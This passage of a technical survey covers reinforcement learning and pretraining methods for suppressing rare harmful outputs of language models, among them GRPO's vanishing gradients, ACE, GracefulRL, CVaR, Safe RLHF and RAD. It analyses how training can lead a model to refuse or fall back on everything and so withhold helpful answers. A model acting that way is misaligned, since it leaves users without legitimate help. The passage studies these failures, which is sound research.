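The average on the right is bounded, so the gradient shrinks in proportion to g. The push of p(1 − p) on a single token shrinks for the same reason. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces this shrinkage but doesn't eliminate it. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the gradient is then at most proportional to √(g(1 − g)). At g = 10⁻⁴, this factor is about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 without the division.

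Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result that also covers rewards with more than two values. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to a prompt, the size of the gradient of the average reward is at most

6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The average reward doesn't appear in this bound. A prompt with uniformly terrible responses can therefore get as little correction as one with uniformly excellent ones.

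Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts whose outputs all get similar rewards still contribute very little to it. Three of the seven text-generation datasets examined contained many prompts whose outputs got low rewards with almost no variation. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for randomness didn't adequately fix the problem.

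### Supplying a good response

The most promising remedy in those tests was to show the model good responses first, through ordinary fine-tuning. The next-token loss gives the strongest gradient on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, where the policy gradient is weak. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward that it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. For harmful outputs, the good response could be a refusal written by a person or a safer model. Developers would still have to find the prompts that lead to harmful outputs, or hope that the fine-tuning generalises to those they haven't found.

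Some methods for making reinforcement learning more efficient avoid prompts on which the model's answers all receive the same reward. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small model to predict which problems will produce varied rewards, then train the main model on those. This matched the results of ordinary GRPO in up to 78% fewer steps. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it finds groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In safety training, both approaches would train least on the prompts where the model is most reliably harmful.

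### A baseline from outside the group

GRPO's advantage takes no account of whether a response is good enough, as *CoRPO* (2025) points out, only of how it compares with the rest of its group. Nie and colleagues replaced the group's average with a fixed standard. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage is

A = 2r − 1

so every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1, whatever the rest of the group looks like. Qwen3.5-9B solved 25.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before training. With groups of four, ordinary GRPO raised this to only 28.4%, while the fixed standard raised it to 73.8%. With groups of eight, the figures were 81.7% and 85.8%.

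The method does less when good responses are nearly impossible. Nie and colleagues prove that the average update from all-wrong groups of size G is (1 − g)^(G−1) ∇g, and ∇g still approaches zero as g does. Suppose a model gives harmful response A a probability of 0.7, harmful response B 0.299, and a refusal 0.001. With a learning rate of 1, a sample of A lowers A's logit by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.299. A sample of B lowers B's logit by 0.701 and raises A's by 0.7. Weighted by how often each response occurs, these changes lower A's logit by only 0.0007 per sample and raise the refusal's by 0.001. The individual updates are large, but they mostly move probability back and forth between the two harmful responses.

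Other results from the same study fit this account. The fixed standard mainly made the model better at producing solutions it could already find. It raised the chance that a single answer was correct by 11.9 percentage points, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts by only 2.2 percentage points.

### Penalising errors that training has reinforced

If a group contains at least one good response, GRPO does penalise the bad ones, but it gives them all the same penalty when their rewards are equal. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, argue that some deserve more. During ordinary GRPO training, they found, a substantial share of wrong answers became much more probable than they had been under the reference model. Their method, Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE), measures this change with the log-ratio

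ℓ = log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

and multiplies the advantage of each wrong answer by

1 + α log(1 + exp(ℓ))

The function log(1 + exp(ℓ)), called softplus, is close to ℓ when ℓ is large and close to zero when ℓ is very negative. The constant α sets the strength, and the table uses the default, α = 1.

| Log-ratio ℓ | Probability compared with the reference model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times as high | 3.13 |
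| 0 | the same | 1.69 |
| −3 | one-twentieth as high | 1.05 |

Correct answers keep their usual advantage. Xu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They reported Pass@k, the percentage chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
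| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| | Pass@32 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pass@1 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| | Pass@32 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Pass@1 | 48.1 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| | Pass@32 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

GRPO lowered Pass@32 in all three models, which suggests that it narrowed the range of solutions they could find. ACE more than reversed this loss in the two Qwen models and recovered part of it in Llama. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems, ACE raised Pass@32 by 1.2 to 2.7 points compared with GRPO. Its gains in Pass@1 on MATH-500 were only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

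ACE was also less selective in these experiments than the multipliers in the first table suggest. Xu and colleagues divided ℓ by the number of tokens so that long and short answers would be treated alike. For a 500-token answer, the average ℓ is 0.004 if the answer has become 7.4 times as probable and −0.006 if it has become one-twentieth as probable. Both multipliers are then about 1.69, so part of the benefit may come from larger penalties on every wrong answer. Replacing softplus with max(0, ℓ), which adds nothing when ℓ is zero or negative, raised Pass@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 91.3% to 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for softplus. Selectivity therefore seems to help, but that comparison didn't include a version that multiplied every penalty by 1.69.

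These tests all use mathematics, so any benefit for harmful text is an inference. A model can improve its pass@32 by keeping many different approaches available, while a developer suppressing harm cares about the chance that a single response is bad. ACE's multiplier depends on how much the model's confidence has grown relative to the reference model, not on how high it is. If the reference model already gave a harmful response a probability of 0.9, the multiplier can't exceed 1.75, even using the whole response's log-ratio. If a response has risen from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, its multiplier is 3.4, although the model will almost never produce it. The method would suit harm that reinforcement learning has made more likely, such as a bad habit encouraged by an earlier flaw in the reward. Because ACE multiplies GRPO's advantage, it has no effect in a group where every response is harmful and every advantage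 is zero.

### When hesitant errors earn a reward

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, measure confidence in a response as s, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They give a correct answer a reward of s and a wrong one a reward of −s. The most confident mistakes therefore get the lowest rewards, and rewards can vary even within a group of answers that are all wrong.

Training with these rewards sometimes collapsed, and the researchers traced the problem to groups in which most answers were wrong. For example, a group of seven answers might contain one correct answer with a reward of 0.3, three hesitant wrong answers with −0.1 each and three confident wrong answers with −0.9 each. The average reward is −0.39. The correct answer is 0.69 above the average, but each hesitant wrong answer is also 0.29 above it, so training gives the three hesitant wrong answers a larger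 combined positive push (0.86) than the correct one. In a test without a safeguard, the model produced only wrong answers within a few steps, and its confidence fell by several orders of magnitude.

The safeguard limits s to values between 0.8 and 1. In the same group, the rewards become 0.8, −0.8 and −0.9, with an average of −0.61, so every wrong answer is now below average. With this limit, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the MATH test from 63.1% with ordinary GRPO to 64.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's from 71.5% to 72.4%. The limit doesn't fully solve the problem when every answer is wrong. If some rewards are −0.8 and others −0.9, the less confident answers are still above average, and dividing by the standard deviation makes this small difference count as much as a large one.

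LENS, a method from Feng and colleagues, gives larger penalties to more confident wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, it subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it gives the group a quarter of the usual weight. Less confident wrong answers therefore gain probability, which Feng and colleagues accept deliberately because it encourages the model to try other approaches. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pass@1 on the MATH test rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 56.6% with LENS, and Pass@16 rose from 72.7% to 75.3%. An unusual wrong approach to a mathematics problem may lead to a correct one, but an unusual threat is no better than a common one, so the same update could simply replace one harmful response with another.

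### Rewarding a safe fallback

A model that can't give a good answer can often do something safer, such as saying that it doesn't know or declining the request. A reward that counts only successes scores these responses the same as failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

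They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question and scoring a correct answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). If a model is right with probability q, the expected score of answering is

q − (1 − q) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q exceeds t. For t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it costs 9. Their proposal is about tests, but Vempala, one of the researchers, argued in a 2025 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that training after pretraining should also penalise errors more than "I don't know".

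If a helpful answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −C, then answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the risk of harm is below 1/(1 + C). Training a model to refuse whenever the risk exceeds one in a million would therefore require a C of about a million.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. Subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1 − c gives 1, 0 and −c/(1 − c), which are the rewards in Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = c.

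### The model that always falls back

A model that says "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and reinforcement learning can settle on that behavior. Arora and colleagues showed this with a small network that had to reach a goal in a maze within 50 steps. As a fallback, it could walk to a nearby safe square. Early in training it reached the goal about 20% of the time, so an attempt was worth about 0.2 on average. When the safe square was worth 0.4, two policy gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, taught the network to go there every time within a few updates. It then almost never reached the goal, so the gradient toward success vanished and it never learned to solve the maze. With RLOO, every tested reward for the safe square from 0.3 up had the same result. At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square.

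The researchers' alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

Like RePULSe's extra term, this objective uses logarithms, so its gradient doesn't shrink as success becomes rare. Arora and colleagues prove that the average gradient stays away from zero even when the model almost always falls back or almost always makes an error, provided that changing the parameters can still shift probability toward a better outcome. The proof assumes unlimited samples, but in practice a group of only errors or only fallbacks produces no update. If success has a probability of 10⁻⁴, about 99.7% of groups of 32 will contain no success.

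Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics with five values of c, the reward for declining to answer, each paired with an instruction about how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the error rate was 8.9% with the most cautious instruction (c = 0.8) and 79.1% with the instruction always to attempt an answer. The success rate was only 3.1 points lower with the cautious instruction. Given these figures, the cautious model must have declined at least 73% of the time, and at most two-thirds of its answers were correct. An attempt with those odds earns at most 0.67 on average under the three-outcome reward, less than the 0.8 for declining, so the model was still somewhat overconfident.

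In Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. A model trained using RLOO with the same reward always fell back. Another approach, which kept the fallback reward below the model's current success rate, had the opposite problem on mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model fell back in about 30% of its answers at first, but almost never after roughly 850 steps.

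None of these experiments involved harmful requests. A refusal would count as a success on those requests and as a fallback only on harmless ones. A developer who gave every refusal the same intermediate reward would risk training a model that refuses everything. To avoid this, the developer would need labels showing which requests are harmless, but those labels are least reliable for the borderline requests that cause over-refusal.

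### When the reward model is wrong

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a reward model has to judge whether text is harmful. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept incorrect bluffs. A reward model's mistakes could be worse on unusual harmful text, such as a threat in the form of a poem, because its training data probably contains few similar examples. It may give such text a high score, with nothing to indicate that the score is unreliable. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of the experiments in this section tested it.

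When every response to a prompt is harmful, one scoring mistake by the reward model can have a large effect on training. If all eight responses in a group score 0, nothing changes. If a threatening poem scores 1 and the other seven responses score 0, GRPO gives the poem an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and each of the others −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to write threatening poems. ACE would not help because it only increases penalties on responses that already count as errors, and a safe fallback would score lower than the poem.

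Harmful responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly can easily outnumber the good responses, just as a classifier's false alarms outnumber real cases when harm is rare. Suppose the model responds harmlessly to a prompt with probability 10⁻⁴, and the reward model gives a high score to every harmless response and to one harmful response in 1,000. Then about 91% of the high-scoring responses are harmful, and reinforcement learning would mostly strengthen those. A person who read ten of the high-scoring responses would expect to find about nine harmful ones, so a small manual check of prompts with very low average rewards could catch the problem before training made it worse.

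## Should the objective limit average harm or the worst cases?

The harm rate ε counts an insult and a working recipe for poison as one harmful response each. Scoring each response by how harmful it is would distinguish them, but the objective must still combine the scores of many responses into one number. Suppose 1% of a "mild" model's responses have a harm score of 1, and 0.01% of a "severe" model's responses have a harm score of 100, with all other responses scoring 0. Both models have an average score of 0.01, so any limit on the average allows both or neither.

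A common alternative is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses.

| Measure | Mild model | Severe model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all responses | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

If a model has only one kind of harm, of size s and probability ε, and every other response costs nothing, then

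CVaR = s × min(1, ε/α)

When α is larger than ε, CVaR is the average harm, sε, divided by α, so measuring the worst 1% or 10% can't distinguish the two models. When α is smaller than ε, CVaR equals s however often the harm occurs. Cutting the mild model's harm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave the average of its worst 0.01% unchanged, so training on that measure would not reward the improvement. The developer has to choose an α close to the harm's frequency, which is often unknown.

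### A limit on average cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's overall preferences. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues instead trained a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harm. They then looked for the most helpful model whose average cost stays within a limit d:

maximise (average r) − β KL, subject to (average c) ≤ d

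Here r is the reward and c is the cost. Keeping them separate makes sense if helpfulness is a poor predictor of safety. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the loss used to train the cost model. One part of the loss, computed for each pair of responses, is −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(safer)), the same comparison that reward models use. Another part pushes a response's cost above zero if people labelled it unsafe and below zero if they labelled it safe.

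During training, the language model maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), where the multiplier λ sets the price of harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the rule for adjusting λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + ηλJ

J is the amount by which a moving average of the cost exceeds the limit, and η is a learning rate. If η = 0.1 and J = 0.5, the multiplier λ rises from 1 to 1.05. When the average cost is below the limit, J is negative and λ falls. Dai and colleagues alternated these adjustments with updates to the language model, and divided the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a large λ would not make the model updates larger.

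Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Suppose every safe response costs −10 and every harmful one +10. If a fraction ε of responses is harmful, the average cost is −10 + 20ε, so limiting the average to zero allows up to half of all responses to be harmful. To allow only one in a million, the developer would have to set the limit at −9.99998, which is far more precise than any cost model. Replacing negative costs with zero would stop the offsetting but would not help separate the mild model from the severe one, since neither has negative costs.

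Rare harm also has almost no influence on the multiplier λ. In the same example, harm at a rate of one in a million raises the average cost by 0.00002. Common harms determine λ, and once the average cost satisfies the limit, λ shrinks, and so does the penalty on rare harms.

Some later methods still limit average harm but change how training enforces the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires statistical confidence that the limit holds, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Greater confidence about the average does not show how the harm is distributed.

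### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the average with CVaR. They apply it to a single reward, so the worst responses are those with the lowest scores:

CVaR(R) = average of R over responses with R ≤ q

where q is the reward that a fraction α of responses do not exceed. Their method, RA-RLHF, samples 128 responses, ranks them by reward and runs PPO on only the lowest-scoring ones.

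Training a model only on its failures from the start would give it few examples of success. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore used the full batch for the first 30 updates and then gradually dropped the best responses. By the end, the model trained on the worst 40% (52 responses) when completing film reviews and the worst 20% (26 responses) when completing Wikipedia comments. The schedule reached these levels 95% of the way through training, so the film-review run spent only 10 of its 194 updates at the final level.

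The experiments tested GPT-2 on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, continuing Wikipedia comments without toxicity, and continuing the openings from RealToxicityPrompts without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
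| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review scores varied considerably across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The toxicity results varied less. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, also improved on film reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single run on 70% of the training data.

These scores describe the worst prompts rather than the worst responses, so a model that continues hostile openings more politely will score well even if it still produces a threat once in 10,000 responses to ordinary prompts. The average over all prompts also rose on RealToxicityPrompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 in one run, so part of the gain may reflect better training in general.

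Batch size limits how rare a harm the method can detect. In a batch of 128, the smallest possible tail is one response, or 0.8% of the batch. A one-in-10,000 harm appears in only 1.3% of such batches. When it does appear, dropping the best 102 responses increases its share of the update about fivefold. In all other batches, the method trains on the most negative or toxic of the ordinary responses. One way to sample the tail more often is to use a second model, as RePULSe does.

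### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's costs with the reference model's at every level, from the safest responses to the worst. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a model's responses do not exceed. If Q_new(q) is no higher than Q_ref(q) for any q, the new model is at least as safe at every level, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), keeps the helpfulness reward and the KL penalty but replaces the limit on average cost with the requirement

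D = ∫ w(q) max( Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ

The integral runs from 0 to 1, κ is the required improvement, and w(q) sets how much each level counts. Setting w = 1 counts all levels equally. Setting w = 10 for the top tenth and zero elsewhere counts only the worst 10%, as CVaR does.

D includes only the levels at which the new model is safer. Suppose every response from the reference model has a harm score of 0, while the new model's responses score −20 in 99.99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 0.01%. With w = 1, D is about 20, well above the κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues required, even though the worst responses have become far more harmful.

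They acknowledge that D doesn't by itself certify dominance. They prove that the weighted average cost falls by D − D′, where D′ is the same integral with the two models exchanged. Requiring D ≥ κ therefore guarantees a fall of at least κ only if D′ is zero. They say that D′ typically approaches zero by the end of training, but the requirement doesn't force it to. With w = 1, D is never smaller than the fall in average cost, so requiring D ≥ κ is no stricter than requiring the average to fall by at least κ, which a Safe RLHF limit can impose.

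The training signal has a similar gap. Where the new model is already worse than the reference, max(Q_ref − Q_new, 0) has zero gradient. Chittepu and colleagues smooth the function using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, but the gradient is still zero for any cost above all those in the reference sample. The exact formula for how a quantile moves during training divides by the density of responses at that quantile's cost, which they don't know and leave out. Because this density is usually low in the tail, leaving it out weakens the training signal for extreme costs relative to typical ones.

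They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with several choices of w. They sampled two responses per prompt and pooled responses across processors to estimate the quantiles. They gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10, which matches κ = 10 because the reference model's average cost was close to zero. They used the cost model from training to classify responses as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful of two responses on HarmBench.

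| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |

With equal weights, RAD performed about as well as Safe RLHF, as expected from the algebra. Concentrating on the worst 10% cut unsafe responses from 7% to 3%. That model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model but a lower cost in its worst tenth, so the choice of objective changed how the remaining harm was distributed. Its small advantage on HarmBench is within the variation between three runs, but the advantage of the power weights is clearer. A version that targeted a single quantile produced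 88% safe responses, fewer than Safe RLHF, and its results varied widely between runs.

These weightings emphasise bad responses in general more than rare ones. The power weighting, w = 3q², never exceeds 3, so the worst 0.01% of responses get only 0.03% of the total weight. It gives the mild model a risk of 0.0297 and the severe model a risk of 0.0300, and a developer could not tell these apart. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% of responses gives both models a risk of exactly 0.1. Estimating quantiles from a larger pool of samples would not help unless the weighting also changed.

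### One model with an adjustable risk level

The right α may differ between a medical service and a tool for writing fiction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so that the developer can change it after training. The objective is

maximise the average of CVaR(G) over prompts and values of α

where G is the reward minus the KL penalty for that response. They compute CVaR separately for each prompt, whereas RA-RLHF ranks responses to different prompts together. A rare failure on an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't have to compete with mediocre responses to difficult ones.

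To avoid ranking samples, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

CVaR(G) = maximum over u of [ u − (1/α) × average of max(u − G, 0) ]

The best u is the boundary of the tail, and a small network learns to predict it from the prompt and α. Responses that score above u incur no penalty, and the objective multiplies each shortfall below u by 1/α. For α = 10⁻⁶, that weight would be a million, but only about one sample in a million would fall below u, so the training signal would be extremely noisy.

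The experiments used much larger tails, training the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With 32 responses per prompt, even the smallest tail contained about three responses. The input α controls how the model mixes five small sets of adjustments to its parameters. For the smallest model, Pythia-70M, these adjustments added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts about 19 categories of harm. The scores are averages from a cost model with the sign reversed, so higher is safer. The fixed models used RA-RLHF at one risk level. The adjustable model used α = 0.2 in the first column and α = 0.8 in the second, and it had not trained on either value.

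| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Adjustable | 8.68 | 9.44 |

The difference between the two fixed models is good evidence that training on a smaller tail improves the worst responses, at least when "worst" means the bottom fifth. The adjustable model also did about as well as separate models trained at α = 0.2 and 0.8, which scored 8.63 and 9.42. For Pythia-70M, raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the score of the worst 20% from 8.55 to 6.12. An independent judge, Gemma 4, slightly preferred the separately trained versions of Pythia-70M on this task, in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

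The results give little reason to choose a less cautious setting for safety. The model fixed at α = 0.1 beat the one fixed at α = 0.9 even on the worst 80% of responses, and Liu and colleagues did not measure helpfulness on these prompts. In one example, they asked Pythia-2.8B how to poison a boss. At α = 0.8, the model still called the idea illegal but then advised the user to have any attempt supervised by a licensed professional, which is less safe than a plain refusal and no more useful.

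Liu and colleagues say there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. They note that energy planners often use values from 0.1 to 0.01, which would still be far too large for a one-in-a-million harm. They warn that a user could weaken the model's caution by choosing a high α, and they recommend that developers allow only a tested range in high-stakes uses.

### Grading penalties by severity

Another way to treat severe harm differently is to penalise each unsafe response in proportion to its severity, as OpenAI did in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The training judges the safety of the model's output instead of the intent behind the request. The reward also gives credit for helping the user directly or indirectly, for example by offering a safer alternative.

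OpenAI reports that models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and substantially more helpful than models trained to refuse. Their remaining failures were also less severe. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its earlier model o3, and the two differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments showed effects in the same direction.

Yes-or-no labels make the mild model look 100 times as bad as the severe one because it fails 100 times as often. A penalty proportional to the severity of the harm corrects this error, and both models then lose 0.01 points per response on average. To favour the mild model, the penalty must grow faster than the severity. If it grows as the square of the severity, the mild model still loses 0.01 points on average, while the severe one loses 1.

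This removes the need to choose α, but training still has to sample the severe response, which now carries a penalty of 10,000 points and appears once in 10,000 samples. The reinforcement learning method must also preserve the difference between penalties, which GRPO's usual scaling can erase.

Any such scheme needs scores that measure the size of the harm, and a cost model trained on comparisons doesn't provide them. The gap between two of its scores reflects how reliably people judge one response to be worse than the other. If people always consider a poison recipe worse than an insult, a gap of 5 points predicts their choice with 99.3% confidence, and widening the gap would lower the loss by at most 0.007. A harm 100 times as great could then score only a few points higher. Safe RLHF and RAD use this compressed scale, so the "average cost" they limit isn't average harm. Graders who rate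 severity directly could provide a better scale, though they would have to agree on how many insults are as bad as one poison recipe.

### What caution costs in helpfulness

A tail objective can cause over-refusal even without the noisy labels discussed earlier. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer loses 100, and that when the model tries to help, one answer in 10,000 is harmful.

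| Measure | Always answering | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.99 | 0 |
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Worst 1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| Worst 0.1% | −9.1 | 0 |

When CVaR applies to a single reward that combines helpfulness and harm, always refusing scores better than always answering once α falls below about 1%, even though it withholds 9,999 helpful answers for each harmful one it prevents. Safe RLHF and RAD apply the limit only to a separate harm score and still maximise average helpfulness, so the developer can tighten the limit in steps and see how much helpfulness is lost at each one.

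RAD's results suggest that focusing on the worst cases need not make a model much less helpful. The version of RAD that concentrated on the worst 10% was safer than Safe RLHF but less helpful, by the reward model's scores. With exponential or power weights, RAD was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and still raised the share of safe responses from 93% to 96%. However, the same reward model guided training, so its scores may miss a loss of helpfulness that people would notice.

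Chaudhary and colleagues instead measured fluency, using perplexity (lower is better). On positive film reviews, perplexity was higher with RA-RLHF than with ordinary RLHF, at 47.4 versus 44.3 for GPT-2 and 23.0 versus 22.1 for GPT-J. The variety of GPT-2's wording barely changed. In a separate comparison, shrinking the tail by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, but also raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76.

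OpenAI's gain in helpfulness is consistent with the table, because its models had more options than answering fully or refusing. If a partial answer without the dangerous details scored 0.6 points and had no risk, it would beat refusal on every row. A model trained on the worst 1% would then give partial answers, and its caution would lower its score by 0.39 points per request instead of 0.99.

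## Does suppression work better during pretraining?

The methods described so far start from a model that can already write harmful text. A developer could instead act during pretraining, before the model learns to write it. If the model never becomes certain of a harmful answer, training doesn't have to correct a confident error. Early suppression may also last longer. Anyone who downloads an openly available model can fine-tune it on any data, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer can undo existing safeguards added after pretraining.

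The simplest early method is filtering, in which the developer uses a classifier or a list of keywords to find harmful documents and removes them before training. Filtering alone is unlikely to make harm very rare. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training collection were toxic. A filter that caught 99% of those and removed nothing else would still leave one toxic document in about 2,200. A model that imitated the filtered collection faithfully would write about 450 toxic documents per million.

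Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that has read little harmful text may fail to recognise it in a user's message. Filtering, like ordinary training, also doesn't explicitly train the model to avoid producing such text. And a filtered model can still use harmful information included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer.

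### Alternatives to ordinary pretraining

An early comparison of these options appeared in Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The models had to avoid toxic text, personal information or badly formatted Python code, and a program scored every sentence or line of code in the training data. The researchers tested five objectives:

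- Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores.
- Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and applied the ordinary loss to everything. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training used the ordinary loss on good sentences and the unlikelihood loss on every token of bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplied the ordinary loss on each sentence by exp(R/T), where R is the sentence's score and T is a constant.
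- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a predicted score from R.

Conditional training gave the best results overall. It lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of general ability. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. The two weighting methods helped only slightly. Their weights are always positive, so the model still learns to imitate bad sentences, though less strongly.

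Of the objectives compared, unlikelihood made the model most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic text but least resistant to prompts designed to extract personal information. The model trained against toxicity also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. Penalising every token of a toxic sentence, including its everyday words, may have caused this.

Korbak and colleagues also switched some models from ordinary to conditional training partway through. On personal information, the average score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 when it covered only the last half of the data, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The models that started conditional training earlier also trained on more labelled text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity. The researchers scored 4,096 samples per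 model, far too few to reveal a one-in-a-million harm.

Later work gives labelling mixed support. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning marker at random positions in unsafe passages. During generation, a search procedure can then discard any continuation after which the model assigns the marker a high probability. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two older ways of labelling each text with its toxicity. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, both methods reduced average toxicity, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on a 100-point scale. On RealToxicityPrompts, they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

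### Harmful text as context only

Labelling still trains the model to write harmful text after a "bad" marker, and anyone who controls the marker can use it to elicit that text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* and propose Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG) instead. SLUNG applies the ordinary loss only to harmless tokens. Harmful tokens stay visible as context, but their loss is either masked or replaced with the unlikelihood loss.

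Suppose a document contains an insult followed by the victim's reaction. With masking, the model isn't trained to predict the insult, but it is still trained to predict the reaction, which is easier if its internal representation of the insult captures what the words mean. The gradient from the reaction therefore improves that representation without directly rewarding the model for producing the insult.

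Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, whose training data had already been filtered for toxicity. They continued its pretraining for about 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit text that had failed the original filter. A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into 97 million tokens of harmless text, 81 million of possibly toxic text and 34 million of definitely toxic text. The table shows the loss applied to each group and the model's perplexity on new, harmless Reddit text.

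| Training | Harmless | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
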